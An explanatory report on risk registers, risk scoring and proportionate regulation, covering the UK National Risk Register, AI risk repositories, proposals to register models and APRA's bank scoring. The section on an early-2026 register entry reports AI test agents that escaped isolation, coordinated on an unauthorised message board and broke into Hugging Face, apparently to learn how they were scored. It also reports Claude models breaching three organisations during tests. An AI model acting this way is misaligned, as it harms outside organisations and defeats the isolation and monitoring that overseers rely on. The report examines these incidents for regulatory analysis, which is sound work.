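# Risk registers, risk scores and proportionate rules for hazards that are poorly understood and keep changing

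## Risk-based regulation and its vocabulary

In risk-based regulation, a regulator estimates how likely each firm, site or product is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then puts most of its limited staff and money where the estimates are highest. Supervisors of banks, factories, food businesses and workplaces in many countries work this way. Their main tools are the risk register (a maintained list of risks, each with its assessment, controls, owner and review date), the risk score (a number or rank for comparing firms or sites) and rules of proportionality, under which the burden of regulation should match the size of the risk. All three depend on a rough estimate of how likely a harm is, and on that estimate staying accurate until the next review, but some hazards meet neither condition.

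### A chemical store beside a river

A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as a pesticide poisonous to fish that is stored in a warehouse on a river bank. Exposure is who and what the hazard can reach, which here means the fish and the people in a town a few kilometres downstream who drink the river water. If the pesticide were moved to a desert, it would be just as poisonous, but there would be almost nothing for it to poison. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that a hazard may cause, given who and what is exposed to it.

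Suppose (the numbers are invented) that without precautions a spill would reach the river about once in 20 years. That likelihood is part of the inherent risk, the risk before controls. A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. The owner could build a bund, a watertight wall around the drums, which would catch nine spills in ten, so that one reached the river only about once in 200 years. A direct phone line to the waterworks would not prevent a spill, but it would make the harm less severe by giving staff time to shut the intake. The risk that remains after controls is the net risk, also called residual risk.

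The step from inherent to net risk depends on somebody's opinion of the controls, which can be wrong. If the bund has a crack that nobody has noticed, a spill into the river recorded as a once-in-200-years event may be closer to once in 20. The legal scholars Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, report that some regulators reviewed their old assessments and found that supervisors routinely overrated firms' management and controls, by about 30%. Some businesses complained of the opposite error in the reviews of five large UK regulators behind the National Audit Office's *Regulatory quality* (2008). They said that inspectors went by the inherent danger of the trade and ignored the firm's own controls and record. Regulators have also differed on how much credit to give for good management. When Black and Baldwin wrote, the Environment Agency for England and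 Wales gave management relatively little weight in its scores, while its Portuguese counterpart multiplied the management score by three to give firms a reason to improve it.

Risk tolerance, or risk appetite, is the level of risk that a regulator or firm has decided to accept. A regulator might accept one spill from a warehouse into a river every 200 years, but not one every 20. The warehouse's owner could well accept a different rate, since the owner may not drink the river's water. Any regulator that relies on firms' own systems faces this problem, because a firm manages risk to protect its profits and market share, and a system that achieves this may still not protect the river enough.

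### Starting from risks instead of rules

The alternative to risk-based regulation is to enforce every rule equally, with the same checklist and timetable for everyone. Philip Hampton's review for the UK Treasury, *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005), describes a regulator that came close to this, the Gaming Board for Great Britain. Its policy was to inspect every casino 12 times a year and every bingo club three times, but in 1998–99 its inspectors visited each casino 21 times on average. The Board had introduced more thorough inspections for riskier premises, but hardly ever used them because very few casinos gave serious cause for concern, and it responded by inspecting London casinos more often.

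Most regulators have more rules than they can enforce in every firm at every moment, so they have always had to choose which rules to enforce, and where. In Black and Baldwin's account, a risk-based system makes this choice explicit and methodical. The regulator begins with the risks it is trying to manage and only then looks at the rules.

Rules do not always match risks. An inspector at the warehouse might find that the owner filed a form late, which breaks a rule but endangers nothing, so the rule looks pointless. The inspector might also find drums stacked beside the door nearest the water, which is plainly dangerous. If no rule forbids this, the inspector has no legal basis for making the owner do anything about it.

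Black and Baldwin find five elements that these systems have in common:

1. The regulator settles its objectives, since a risk is always a risk *to* something. An environmental regulator looks at the warehouse and thinks of the river, where a workplace safety regulator thinks of fumes and fire.
2. It decides its own risk tolerance: which kinds of risk it will put up with, and how much of each.
3. It assesses the hazard, or the adverse event, and the likelihood of it happening. This covers both the inherent risk of the business and the quality of its management and controls.
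4. It gives firms or activities a score or a rank on the strength of that assessment.
5. It ties supervision, inspection and often enforcement to the scores.

Regulators apply this outline in different ways. Environmental regulators tend to calculate scores arithmetically, and in England and Ireland the firms often did the calculations themselves. Financial supervisors and UK food inspectors relied more on the judgement of experienced officials. Financial regulators also use the terms "impact" and "probability", where environmental and food regulators use "hazard" and "risk". Some scores are only traffic-light ratings, while the UK's Financial Services Authority had fifteen categories. In every case the score looks more certain than the judgement behind it, because it leaves out the assessor's doubts. Most assessors did not record whether they expected a score to rise or fall. Canada's banking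 regulator, OSFI, was an exception, requiring its supervisors to state the direction of change and how long they thought it would take.

Black and Baldwin illustrate a difficulty with the fifth element using two imaginary companies. Millco presents 80 units of risk, but it has one site and cooperative managers, so £5,000 of enforcement reduces the risk to 20. Scatterco presents 90 units, but it is disorganised and spread over many sites, so the same £5,000 reduces the risk only to 70. A regulator that targets the highest score would spend the money on Scatterco and remove 20 units of risk, although spending it on Millco would remove 60.

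Including cooperativeness in the score doesn't fix this. Giving uncooperative firms higher scores sends money where it achieves least, while giving them lower scores teaches firms that they benefit from being uncooperative. Black and Baldwin would have regulators assess risk and cooperativeness separately and decide openly how to trade them off. That requires forecasting what an intervention will achieve, which they concede is extremely hard for rare and unusual risks.

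### From a few UK regulators to a general duty

By the early 2000s several UK regulators, including the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive, the Food Standards Agency and the Financial Services Authority, had built their own systems of this kind. Black (2005) gave particular attention to the Financial Services Authority's system, ARROW, in *The emergence of risk-based regulation and the new public management*. The Treasury pushed for all regulators to do the same. In 2004 the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked Hampton to look for ways to reduce the burden of inspections and paperwork on business without lowering standards of protection.

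Hampton looked at 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than 3 million inspections a year. Of the national regulators, 36 used some sort of risk assessment, but only 25 rewarded good performers with fewer visits or lighter reporting. Even where assessments existed, inspectors often did not follow them. In 2002–03, local trading standards officers visited only 60% of the premises they had classed as high-risk, but made more than 71,000 inspections of low-risk ones. One pet cemetery, licensed as a waste site, received eight inspections a year.

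After criticism on that last point, the Environment Agency introduced a risk assessment for waste sites, and its inspections there fell from 125,000 a year to 84,000. Hampton cites this as an example of the benefit. The reduction in effort is impressive, but the inspection figures don't measure pollution, which could have risen or fallen.

Hampton recommended that regulators base everything they do on risk assessment and carry out no inspection without a reason. The one apparent exception was that they should always carry out a few random inspections, to test the risk assessment and keep low-risk firms honest. He estimated that the whole programme could eliminate up to a third of inspections, about a million a year. The government accepted all 35 of his recommendations, according to Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators*.

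Section 21 of the UK's Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 only obliges regulators to "have regard to" certain principles: that their activities should be transparent, accountable, proportionate and consistent, and that they should target only cases in which action is needed. This duty gives way to any other legal requirement on the regulator. Black and Baldwin describe a stronger obligation, writing that all UK regulators came under a statutory duty to develop and use risk-based frameworks, and cite a code of practice from 2007. An impact assessment by BIS, then the UK's business department, noted a feeling that the code had made "little difference to regulator behaviour" because regulators' other statutory duties overrode it. BIS was arguing for a new duty at the time, so it had some reason to find the old one weak, but its explanation fits the wording of the Act.

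A revised version, the UK government's *Regulators' Code* (2014), is still in place, and nearly all regulators must have regard to it when they set their policies. It covers more than 50 national bodies, including the main financial regulators, according to HSF Kramer's *UK new Regulators' Code now in force* (2014).

The approach spread abroad as regulators adapted one another's models. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, based its model on those of Canada's OSFI and the UK's Financial Services Authority, and regulators in the Netherlands and Indonesia then adapted the Australian version. Singapore drew on the Canadian model, while France and Colombia drew on the British one. In environmental regulation, Ireland drew on the framework for England and Wales, and Portugal combined the Irish framework with a Dutch one. Each country changed what it adopted, and Black and Baldwin warn that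 two systems that look alike on paper can work quite differently.

### Which failures to accept

A regulator that concentrates on high scores chooses to pay less attention to low ones, and sooner or later something with a low score will go wrong. Suppose the warehouse scores low, is visited every five years, and poisons the river in year four. The regulator may have followed its system exactly, and the score may even have been reasonable, since unlikely events do happen, but the regulator will still find this hard to explain to the town.

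Black and Baldwin use the term "political risk" for the danger that politicians, the media and the public will tolerate less risk than the regulator thought acceptable. No calculation can remove this danger. Data may show how often bunds fail, but not how many fish deaths are acceptable in exchange for one fewer inspection, or whether it is worse to burden a safe firm or to overlook a dangerous one. Somebody has to make those choices, and scoring systems tend to build them into thresholds and weights, where they look like technical settings. Managers in some agencies promoted the risk-based approach to staff as protection from blame. It protected them only if senior managers accepted in advance that staff would leave some things undone and make some mistakes.

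Black and Baldwin argue that a regulator needs enough political support to act aggressively against firms, which they call a "political licence". Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, the UK government was proud of its "light touch" regulation, and the heads of the Financial Services Authority and the Bank of England later told Parliament how much hostility they would have met if they had tried to restrain the banks. After banks began to fail, beginning with Northern Rock, politicians and the public lost much of their faith in this approach. Black and Baldwin observe that regulators can lose the freedom to set their own tolerance for risk in a crisis.

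UK ministers and regulators are now publicly debating how much harm regulators should tolerate. The UK government's action plan of March 2025 blamed excessive caution on the incentive for politicians and regulators to avoid criticism when regulation fails to prevent harm. The chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, had already written to the Prime Minister that reform would depend on ministers accepting that the regulator would take greater risks. In that letter, *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025), he wrote, "We will not stop all harm when making risk-based choices", a passage quoted in Investing.com's *UK finance regulator warns government over 'harm' from reduced regulation* (2025). He suggested that the government help to define "tolerable failures".

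Defining acceptable risk would involve trade-offs like the one in mortgage lending. If the regulator relaxes the test of whether borrowers can afford their loans, more people can buy a home and more of them will lose it. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) uses this example, and found that the two departments behind the action plan had not asked other departments to state how much risk they wanted their regulators to accept. Under the UK government's *Regulator Sponsorship Charter* (July 2026), departments should now consider when and where they can give regulators a steer on "acceptable risk thresholds". This is a small step, because it only commits departments to considering the question, and a minister who names a threshold will have to defend it after the next failure.

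### Hazards without a reliable number

The figure of one spill in 20 years presumably comes from the records of many similar warehouses over many years. Regulators often have no such records. Black and Baldwin note that some regulators deal with events too rare to yield a dependable frequency, or with what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where no probability is available. A hazard is poorly characterised when nobody knows its causes, likelihood or consequences well enough to give a reliable probability, as when the drums hold a new, untested compound. If the owner changes the contents of the drums every month, the hazard is also non-stationary, meaning that its probabilities or consequences change over time and past frequencies are a misleading guide to the future.

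Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, poses hazards that are poorly understood and keep changing. These hazards are dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and there is no long record of comparable models to use in estimating how often such a capability leads to serious harm. Developers also keep replacing the models, and people find new uses for the ones already in service, so an assessment can be out of date before the next review. A regulator can still list these risks in a register and score each one, but it is much less clear what the scores would mean.

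## What a risk register records

A risk register is usually a table with one row for each risk. For the pesticide warehouse by the river, one row might be for a spill into the water.

### The columns of a row

The row begins with an event, which here is pesticide getting into the river. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which is guidance for departments, defines a risk as "a potential future event that affects your objectives". By that definition, neither "pesticide" nor "poor maintenance" is a risk. Pesticide is the hazard, and poor maintenance belongs in the next column, for causes, along with a forklift driver puncturing a drum. Then come the consequences, such as dead fish and a town without tap water. Separating causes from consequences is useful because different people can act on them. The warehouse manager can train the forklift drivers, and the waterworks can keep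 a few days' supply in reserve.

The likelihood and impact columns hold numbers or bands, and the controls column lists the bund and the phone line to the waterworks. A careful assessor fills in likelihood and impact twice, before and after controls, so that a reader can see how much the ratings depend on the controls. The last two columns give an owner, who must act if the risk grows, and a review date, by which somebody must check the row again.

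A person who knows the warehouse well can fill in about half of this row without any data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards in treating this step, identification, as a separate stage. Identification covers the sources of a risk, the possible events, the controls and the consequences, and the analysis that follows covers likelihood and severity. A row with no likelihood can still be useful, because the manager can repair a cracked bund without knowing how often bunds crack.

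Scores from different registers are not directly comparable. In the Office of the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Corporate Risk Register* (2026), which Ireland's public auditor keeps for its own organisation, a likelihood of 5 means "already happening". In the UK's national register, it means any chance above 25%. A risk on one register may also be missing from another. NHS England's *Risk management* describes a board meeting in March 2026 at which members asked how preparations for emergencies related to the organisation's own registers. Its strategic register included cyber risk but not a pandemic, which is near the top of the national register. NHS England explained that the national register covers risks to the whole country, while its own registers cover risks to the organisation. That is reasonable, although a pandemic might also be expected to affect a health service badly.

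### Other things called registers

The word "register" has two other meanings in regulation. One is a list of the people, firms or products that a regulator oversees. In the United States, cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings all have to be on such a list (Hadfield, 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). The EU's REACH system does something similar for chemicals. An entry need not mention danger. Officials use the list to find out what exists and who is responsible for it. They can also threaten to remove someone from it, which for a doctor or stockbroker means losing the right to work.

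The other kind of register records what has already happened. In 1986 the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they have released into air, water and land. The inventory measures only releases, and harm has to be assessed separately, so a tonne of solvent released upwind of a school counts the same as a tonne released in a desert.

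To fill in the likelihood column, a regulator needs both the record of spills and the list of licensed sites, because the spill rate is the number of spills a year divided by the number of sites. Suppose the record shows ten spills a year from pesticide warehouses. If the list shows 200 warehouses, each has a spill about once every 20 years on average, but if it shows only 20, each has one about every two years.

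### The UK's national register

The UK's National Risk Register lists risks to the whole country. It is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It has 95 entries, eight of which are linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each risk has a government department as its owner. That department assesses the risk, and a panel of experts under an independent chair then reviews the assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

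Departments assess each risk by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the event after they set aside highly unlikely ones. In the 2026 pandemic entry, the scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population. The likelihood score is for that scenario, not pandemics in general. Because a milder pandemic is more likely and a worse one less likely, the score depends partly on how severe a scenario the department chose. At the warehouse, "one drum leaks" and "every drum leaks" would be in quite different places on the grid, although the hazard is the same.

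The scales are in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025):

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Assessors rate seven kinds of impact from 0 to 5, including deaths, cost, and damage to essential services, the environment and international relations, then combine the ratings into one impact score. The steps between scores are large because the risks differ enormously, and each likelihood band is roughly five times the one below it. The top bands have no upper limit, so an event with a 30% chance gets the same likelihood score as one that is almost certain, and a disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same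 score for deaths as one that kills 200,000.

The likelihood of a non-malicious risk, such as a storm, is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism, the period is two years, because threats from people can change faster. Assessors estimate the likelihood of malicious risks from the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of the targets.

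The same grid shows risks assessed over different periods, so it takes some care to read. A storm with a 10% likelihood over five years and an attack with a 10% likelihood over two years both score 4 for likelihood. If the chance is the same every year, the storm has about a 2.1% chance of happening in any given year and the attack about 5.1%, which is nearly two and a half times as high.

Officials also rate their confidence in each assessment and show it on the risk's own page as lines extending from the dot. These lines can cover a wide range. For a new 2026 entry on a mass digital outage, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The summary grid shows this risk only as a number in one box.

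The register covers only acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. The government removed them from the register after the 2020 edition because estimating probability and impact works less well for continuous risks. It now assesses them separately, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists 26. Chronic risks can also affect acute ones. Climate change, for example, makes floods more likely and more severe.

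### Covid and the reviews of 2021

The House of Lords appointed a committee on risk assessment and risk planning in October 2020, after Covid had already tested the UK's risk management system. The committee called the system "deficient and too inflexible" in the UK Parliament's announcement of its conclusions, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. It objected to centralised and opaque risk assessment, and wanted the country to prepare better for events it had never experienced. The committee's full report was the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021).

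The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, later described the failure in a parliamentary debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023). An official had told the committee that other governments regarded the UK's assessment as a gold standard. The assessment ranked a pandemic among the highest-priority risks, but the planners had influenza in mind. The committee heard that a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths, but by the time of the debate there had been about 211,000.

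The risk was in the register, near the top, but its scenario was flawed. Planners had assumed that a plan for influenza would mostly work for other diseases that spread through the air, and they had a separate, much smaller scenario for anything else. This kind of error is hard to notice in a register because every column is filled in.

In the same year, the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the classified assessment's method at the government's request, and it later published the lessons as *Building resilience*. It recommended using several scenarios for each risk instead of one, and paying more attention to how one risk can trigger another. It also thought decisions should depend more on impact and the state of preparations than on likelihood. This is sensible for rare events, because likelihood is what assessors know least about. But it leaves them no obvious way to choose between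 two catastrophes when they can afford to prepare for only one.

The government said that it agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report, in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). It then made a number of changes:

- In 2023 it based the public register directly on the classified assessment for the first time and disclosed more of it, a change that the UK Government's *Foreword* to that edition presents as greater openness.
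- It moved from one influenza-like pandemic to varied scenarios, which now cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.
- By 2025 it had dropped the fixed cycle of reassessment, so that officials can update a risk whenever the evidence changes.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, thought that the 2023 changes did not go far enough. It wanted officials to assess vulnerability for acute risks as well as chronic ones, including how well the existing precautions work and how fast a crisis would arrive. If the warehouse were in the published register, its entry would cover how far the pesticide might spread in more detail than how well the bund works.

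Reassessment can change a risk's score sharply even when the danger itself has barely changed. Officials put the failure of water infrastructure in the lowest impact band, "minor", in the 2025 edition and in the highest, "catastrophic", in the 2026 edition. According to the 2026 guide, further analysis had found much more severe effects on essential services than expected. The process caught this, but anyone who used the 2025 score to set priorities would have put loss of drinking water near the bottom.

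### Where the UK has put AI

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported at the time, but it still has no separate entry. The government classes it as a chronic risk. The 2026 edition covers AI within the entries for acute risks, where departments have to show how chronic risks, including AI, make those acute risks worse. The guide's main example is cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and easier for less skilled attackers to carry out. Defence Online (2026) reports seven new risks in this edition, several of which involve attacks on digital systems or failures in them.

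In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked whether the next national register would include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. He replied that such scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two years earlier, the department had promised to begin publishing that register in spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The department no longer exists, because the government split its work between two other departments and the Cabinet Office in 2026 (UK Government, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). A register can remain in use after this kind of reorganisation, but every row that listed the department as its owner needs a new owner.

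AI is not obviously a chronic risk. Its effects on jobs or on trust in the news may well be gradual, but an AI system that breaks into a hospital's computers over a weekend would be an acute event by the government's own definition. The current arrangement leaves it to the owner of the hospital entry in the register to anticipate such an attack.

### Lists of AI risks and records of AI incidents

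Researchers have compiled much longer lists than any government's. The best known, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) by Slattery and colleagues at MIT, contains 777 risks drawn from 43 existing frameworks. It sorts them by subject and by cause. The causal categories record whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system is deployed. About 65% of the risks arose after deployment and only about 10% before it. That could mean testing and training are comparatively safe, or that few people had written about the risks at those stages.

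Somebody starting a register can check the repository for risks they have forgotten. It only supplies candidates for the event and cause columns, because its entries have no likelihood, controls, owner or review date. There are 777 entries, so a company also has to choose which ones to work on.

Incident databases record harm that has already occurred. The AI Incident Database, which McGregor described in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), borrows the idea from aviation, where investigators study each crash to prevent similar ones. Airlines have to report accidents, but the AI database relies mostly on what journalists and others have made public. It therefore overrepresents failures that are newsworthy, happen in public and hurt people who can complain in a language the editors read, and it may miss failures inside a company's own laboratory.

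This means the databases can show that something is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. If the number of entries doubles in a year, there may have been twice as many failures, twice as many people using AI, or more reporters covering it. Nobody has a complete list of the AI systems in use, so there is no denominator for calculating a failure rate.

### Registering models and agents

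Hadfield wants governments to start such a list for the most advanced models. She points out that the US has no registration system specifically for AI, though China registers algorithms and chatbots. Under her 2023 proposal with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, a developer would have to tell the government in confidence about a frontier model before deploying it in that country. The developer would disclose the model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, the tests already run, and any known capabilities and risks, but the model would not have to pass any test.

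The original threshold was just beyond GPT-4, the largest model of the time. It marks the point at which officials can no longer see what companies are building. Hadfield is clear that it was never an estimate of where danger begins, and she expected it to move. The government can therefore ask about a model without anyone first having to prove that it is dangerous, which avoids a problem with most AI rules.

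Enforcement would work partly through customers. A business that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, as employers do if they fail to check that a worker may legally work. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend registrations, and buyers would have to stop using the models. Hadfield accepts that this needs technical work, perhaps an automatic check each time a customer's software calls a model. For some hazards, the bigger gap is that the duty to register begins when a developer wants to deploy a model, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

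Hadfield also proposes registering and identifying AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Chan and colleagues made a related case in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), partly because an investigator may not know whom to investigate when an AI system causes an incident. An identifier would help with agents that their operators deploy openly, but less with an agent that has entered a system it shouldn't be in, unless that system refuses access to anything without an identifier.

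### Risks that no framework owns

The owner column can be empty because everyone has decided that the risk is somebody else's. Andrew Maynard calls these "orphan risks" in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), published on Future of Being Human. He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published since 2023. Some were voluntary safety frameworks, and others were written to comply with the law.

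Maynard's main example is persuasion. In December 2023 OpenAI listed it as one of four risk categories it would track, each with a scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed it, because it now defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said that persuasion did not fit. In May 2026 a similar category returned under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document OpenAI wrote to meet new requirements in California and the EU. He sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown over that year, but regulators had begun to influence the list.

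He infers that a risk tends to stay on a company's voluntary list if people can measure it, it is severe enough, an outsider can audit it, and dealing with it does not put the company at too great a disadvantage to its competitors. "Safety differential" is his term for the gap between the list a company chooses and the list regulators require.

The persuasion case supports Maynard well on severity. It is weaker evidence for the filter of competitive cost, because the same events would have followed if OpenAI had simply thought a short list was easier to manage. OpenAI also said it would keep handling persuasion through its usage policies, so the risk lost its published thresholds and commitments but still received some attention. Maynard rewrote the paper from a version he had produced with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares.

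### An entry from early 2026

The event in the full example row is "an AI agent under test acts on outside systems without authorisation". By early 2026 it was reasonable to include this in a register. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list a Californian law and the EU's code of practice among the measures that already dealt with loss of control. The example is also a much better event to record than "loss of control", which is too vague to assess. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies such risks, found that some definitions of loss of control include failures that already happen, while others apply only to systems far more advanced than today's. Its researchers extracted 12 concrete scenarios from 130 works.

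The event took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

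The middle column below is what a competent assessor might have written a few months earlier.

| Column | Entry in early 2026 | Against July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An agent in a security test gets into an outside organisation's systems | Right, but for one agent |
| Cause | Faulty isolation; the agent pursues its task beyond its permitted targets | Mostly right |
| Consequence | Repairs and possible loss of data for the victim; the developer stops the test | Right, but too small |
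| Likelihood | Blank | Still hard to fill |
| Impact | Probably low, upper end unknown | Still hard to fill |
| Controls | Isolated test environment; monitoring; staff who can stop the test | Wrong, if rated effective |
| Owner | The developer's head of security testing | Incomplete |
| Review date | Every quarter | Too late |

The event column is wrong to describe a single agent, and this error affects everything after it. One agent that strays is a problem for whoever is watching it, but when hundreds share what they learn, someone also needs to watch for messages between them, and the early entry gives no reason to do so. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) had already described the dangers of groups of agents, so a more careful assessor might have used the plural.

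The cause column is more accurate. An assessor might have guessed that an agent would break out to steal the answers to its test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, which is close enough to that guess that the same precautions would apply. The consequences went beyond those in the entry, since OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

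The controls column would have misled readers the most. If the assessor had rated isolation as effective, the net risk would have come out low, and the row would have dropped down the list. Monitoring did not make up for the weak isolation. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

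Impact was hard to score before the event and still is. On the UK scales, a break-in at one company could score very low for deaths and not much higher for cost. It also falls far short of the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so anyone using that definition to choose what to include might have left the row out. The incident is serious mostly because of what it implies about the next one, and a register has no column for recording that.

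The risk's owner could have been OpenAI, which ran the test and could have changed it. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. A UK official would also have been a weak choice. When an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control, the minister's answer of March 2026, published in Parallel Parliament, referred to research by the AI Security Institute, a government body. The House of Lords Library notes that the UK has no legislation specific to AI, so a department could have been listed as the owner without gaining any power over the test.

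A quarterly review would not have helped. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. An outside assessor who reviewed the row at the end of June would have found no public sign of this and would probably have left the row unchanged. The UK government published its new national register on 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and two days before anyone outside could have heard of the attack.

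The likelihood remains to be scored. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* gives a 10–20% chance of losing control of an AI system within five years, which would score 4 on the UK scale, but losing control is a broader and vaguer event than this one. The UK method would not have settled the likelihood either, because it treats accidents and attacks differently, and this was an attack that no person had intended. An assessor would have had to either call it an accident and look for past frequencies over five years, or call it malicious and estimate the intent of a piece of software.

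After July, a score of 5 is easy to defend, since similar events had happened at two companies within a few months. A rate is harder to work out. The numerator is now at least four organisations, and the denominator is the number of comparable tests that developers ran, most of which ended without incident and never made the news. Developers have those figures, and Hadfield's registry would collect some of them, because developers would have to disclose the tests they have run.

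## How financial supervisors score firms

A national register compares the dangers facing one country, while a bank supervisor has to compare hundreds of firms and decide which to visit next month. Financial regulators therefore give each firm a score. They have an advantage over most other regulators because credit rating agencies have long records of how often firms with a given rating default on their debts.

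Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, checks that banks, insurers and pension funds can keep their financial promises. It introduced a scoring system called PAIRS in October 2002 and began to replace it in 2020. APRA used PAIRS to estimate how likely a firm was to fail and how much damage the failure would do. APRA's *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018) sets out nearly all of the arithmetic. APRA did not aim to prevent every failure, and thought that trying to would burden firms for little benefit.

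### Twelve scores for one bank

The supervisor scores a firm in 12 categories, each from 0 (best) to 4 (worst), to the nearest tenth. Nine categories cover risk, and the other three cover capital, the firm's buffer against unexpected losses.

Six of the nine risk categories get two scores each, one for inherent risk and one for management and control. The net risk is the simple average of the two. The other three categories, the board, management and risk governance, get only a net score, presumably because they are controls themselves. The supervisor gives each category a significance weight based on how much it matters to the firm's business, and the weights add up to 100%.

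A hypothetical bank lends money for 25-year mortgages and raises much of it by borrowing from other financial firms for a few months at a time. It has to keep finding new lenders, so it has a high liquidity risk, which is the risk of running out of cash to pay what it owes. The supervisor scores this inherent risk at 3 but scores the controls at 1, because it thinks highly of the team that manages the bank's borrowing.

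| Category | Inherent risk | Controls | Net risk | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | – | – | 2.0 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Management | – | – | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Risk governance | – | – | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Strategy and planning | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Liquidity | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Operational | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Credit | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.30 |
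| Market and investment | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Insurance | – | – | – | 0% | 0 |
| **Net risk total** | | | | **100%** | **1.80** |

Capital support has its own total. For most kinds of firm, existing capital counts for 50% of it, earnings for 25% and access to new capital for 25%. If the invented bank scores 1.6, 1.6 and 2.4 on these, its capital total is also 1.8.

The supervisor combines the two totals into an "overall risk of failure", also scored from 0 to 4. APRA's guide gives no formula for this step, but both totals here are 1.8, so any average of them is 1.8.

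### From a score to supervisory attention

A firm that scores 4 is far more than twice as likely to fail as one that scores 2, so APRA raises the overall score to the fourth power to get a probability index. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give indexes of 1, 16, 81 and 256. APRA chose the fourth power because it roughly matches rating agencies' records of defaults, with a score of 2 corresponding to a rating of BBB- and a score of 4 to CCC. A firm with an index of 16 is about 16 times as likely to fail as one with an index of 1, but the index doesn't give the percentage chance of failure for either.

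The invented bank's index is 1.8 to the fourth power, or about 10.5. APRA also puts each firm in one of five probability bands, and this bank is in the middle one, "Upper Medium".

The impact index starts from a firm's liabilities, roughly what it owes depositors or policyholders. APRA measures these as a share of the market, so that firms don't move into higher bands just because the industry has grown. It then lowers the result for branches of foreign banks, because they have no ordinary savers, and raises it for insurers that customers would struggle to replace. Typical values are 0.25 for low impact, 2.25 for medium, 22.5 for high and 225 for extreme. Supervisors can move a firm into a higher band if its failure would do more damage than its size suggests.

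The last number is the supervisory attention index, the square root of probability times impact. If the bank's impact is high (22.5), its index is the square root of 10.5 × 22.5, or about 15. Most Australian firms scored 6 or less, and only a handful could reach 135.

APRA describes probability and impact as equally weighted, which is true of the two indices. But the probability index is already a fourth power, so the formula simplifies to:

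attention = (overall risk of failure)² × √(impact index)

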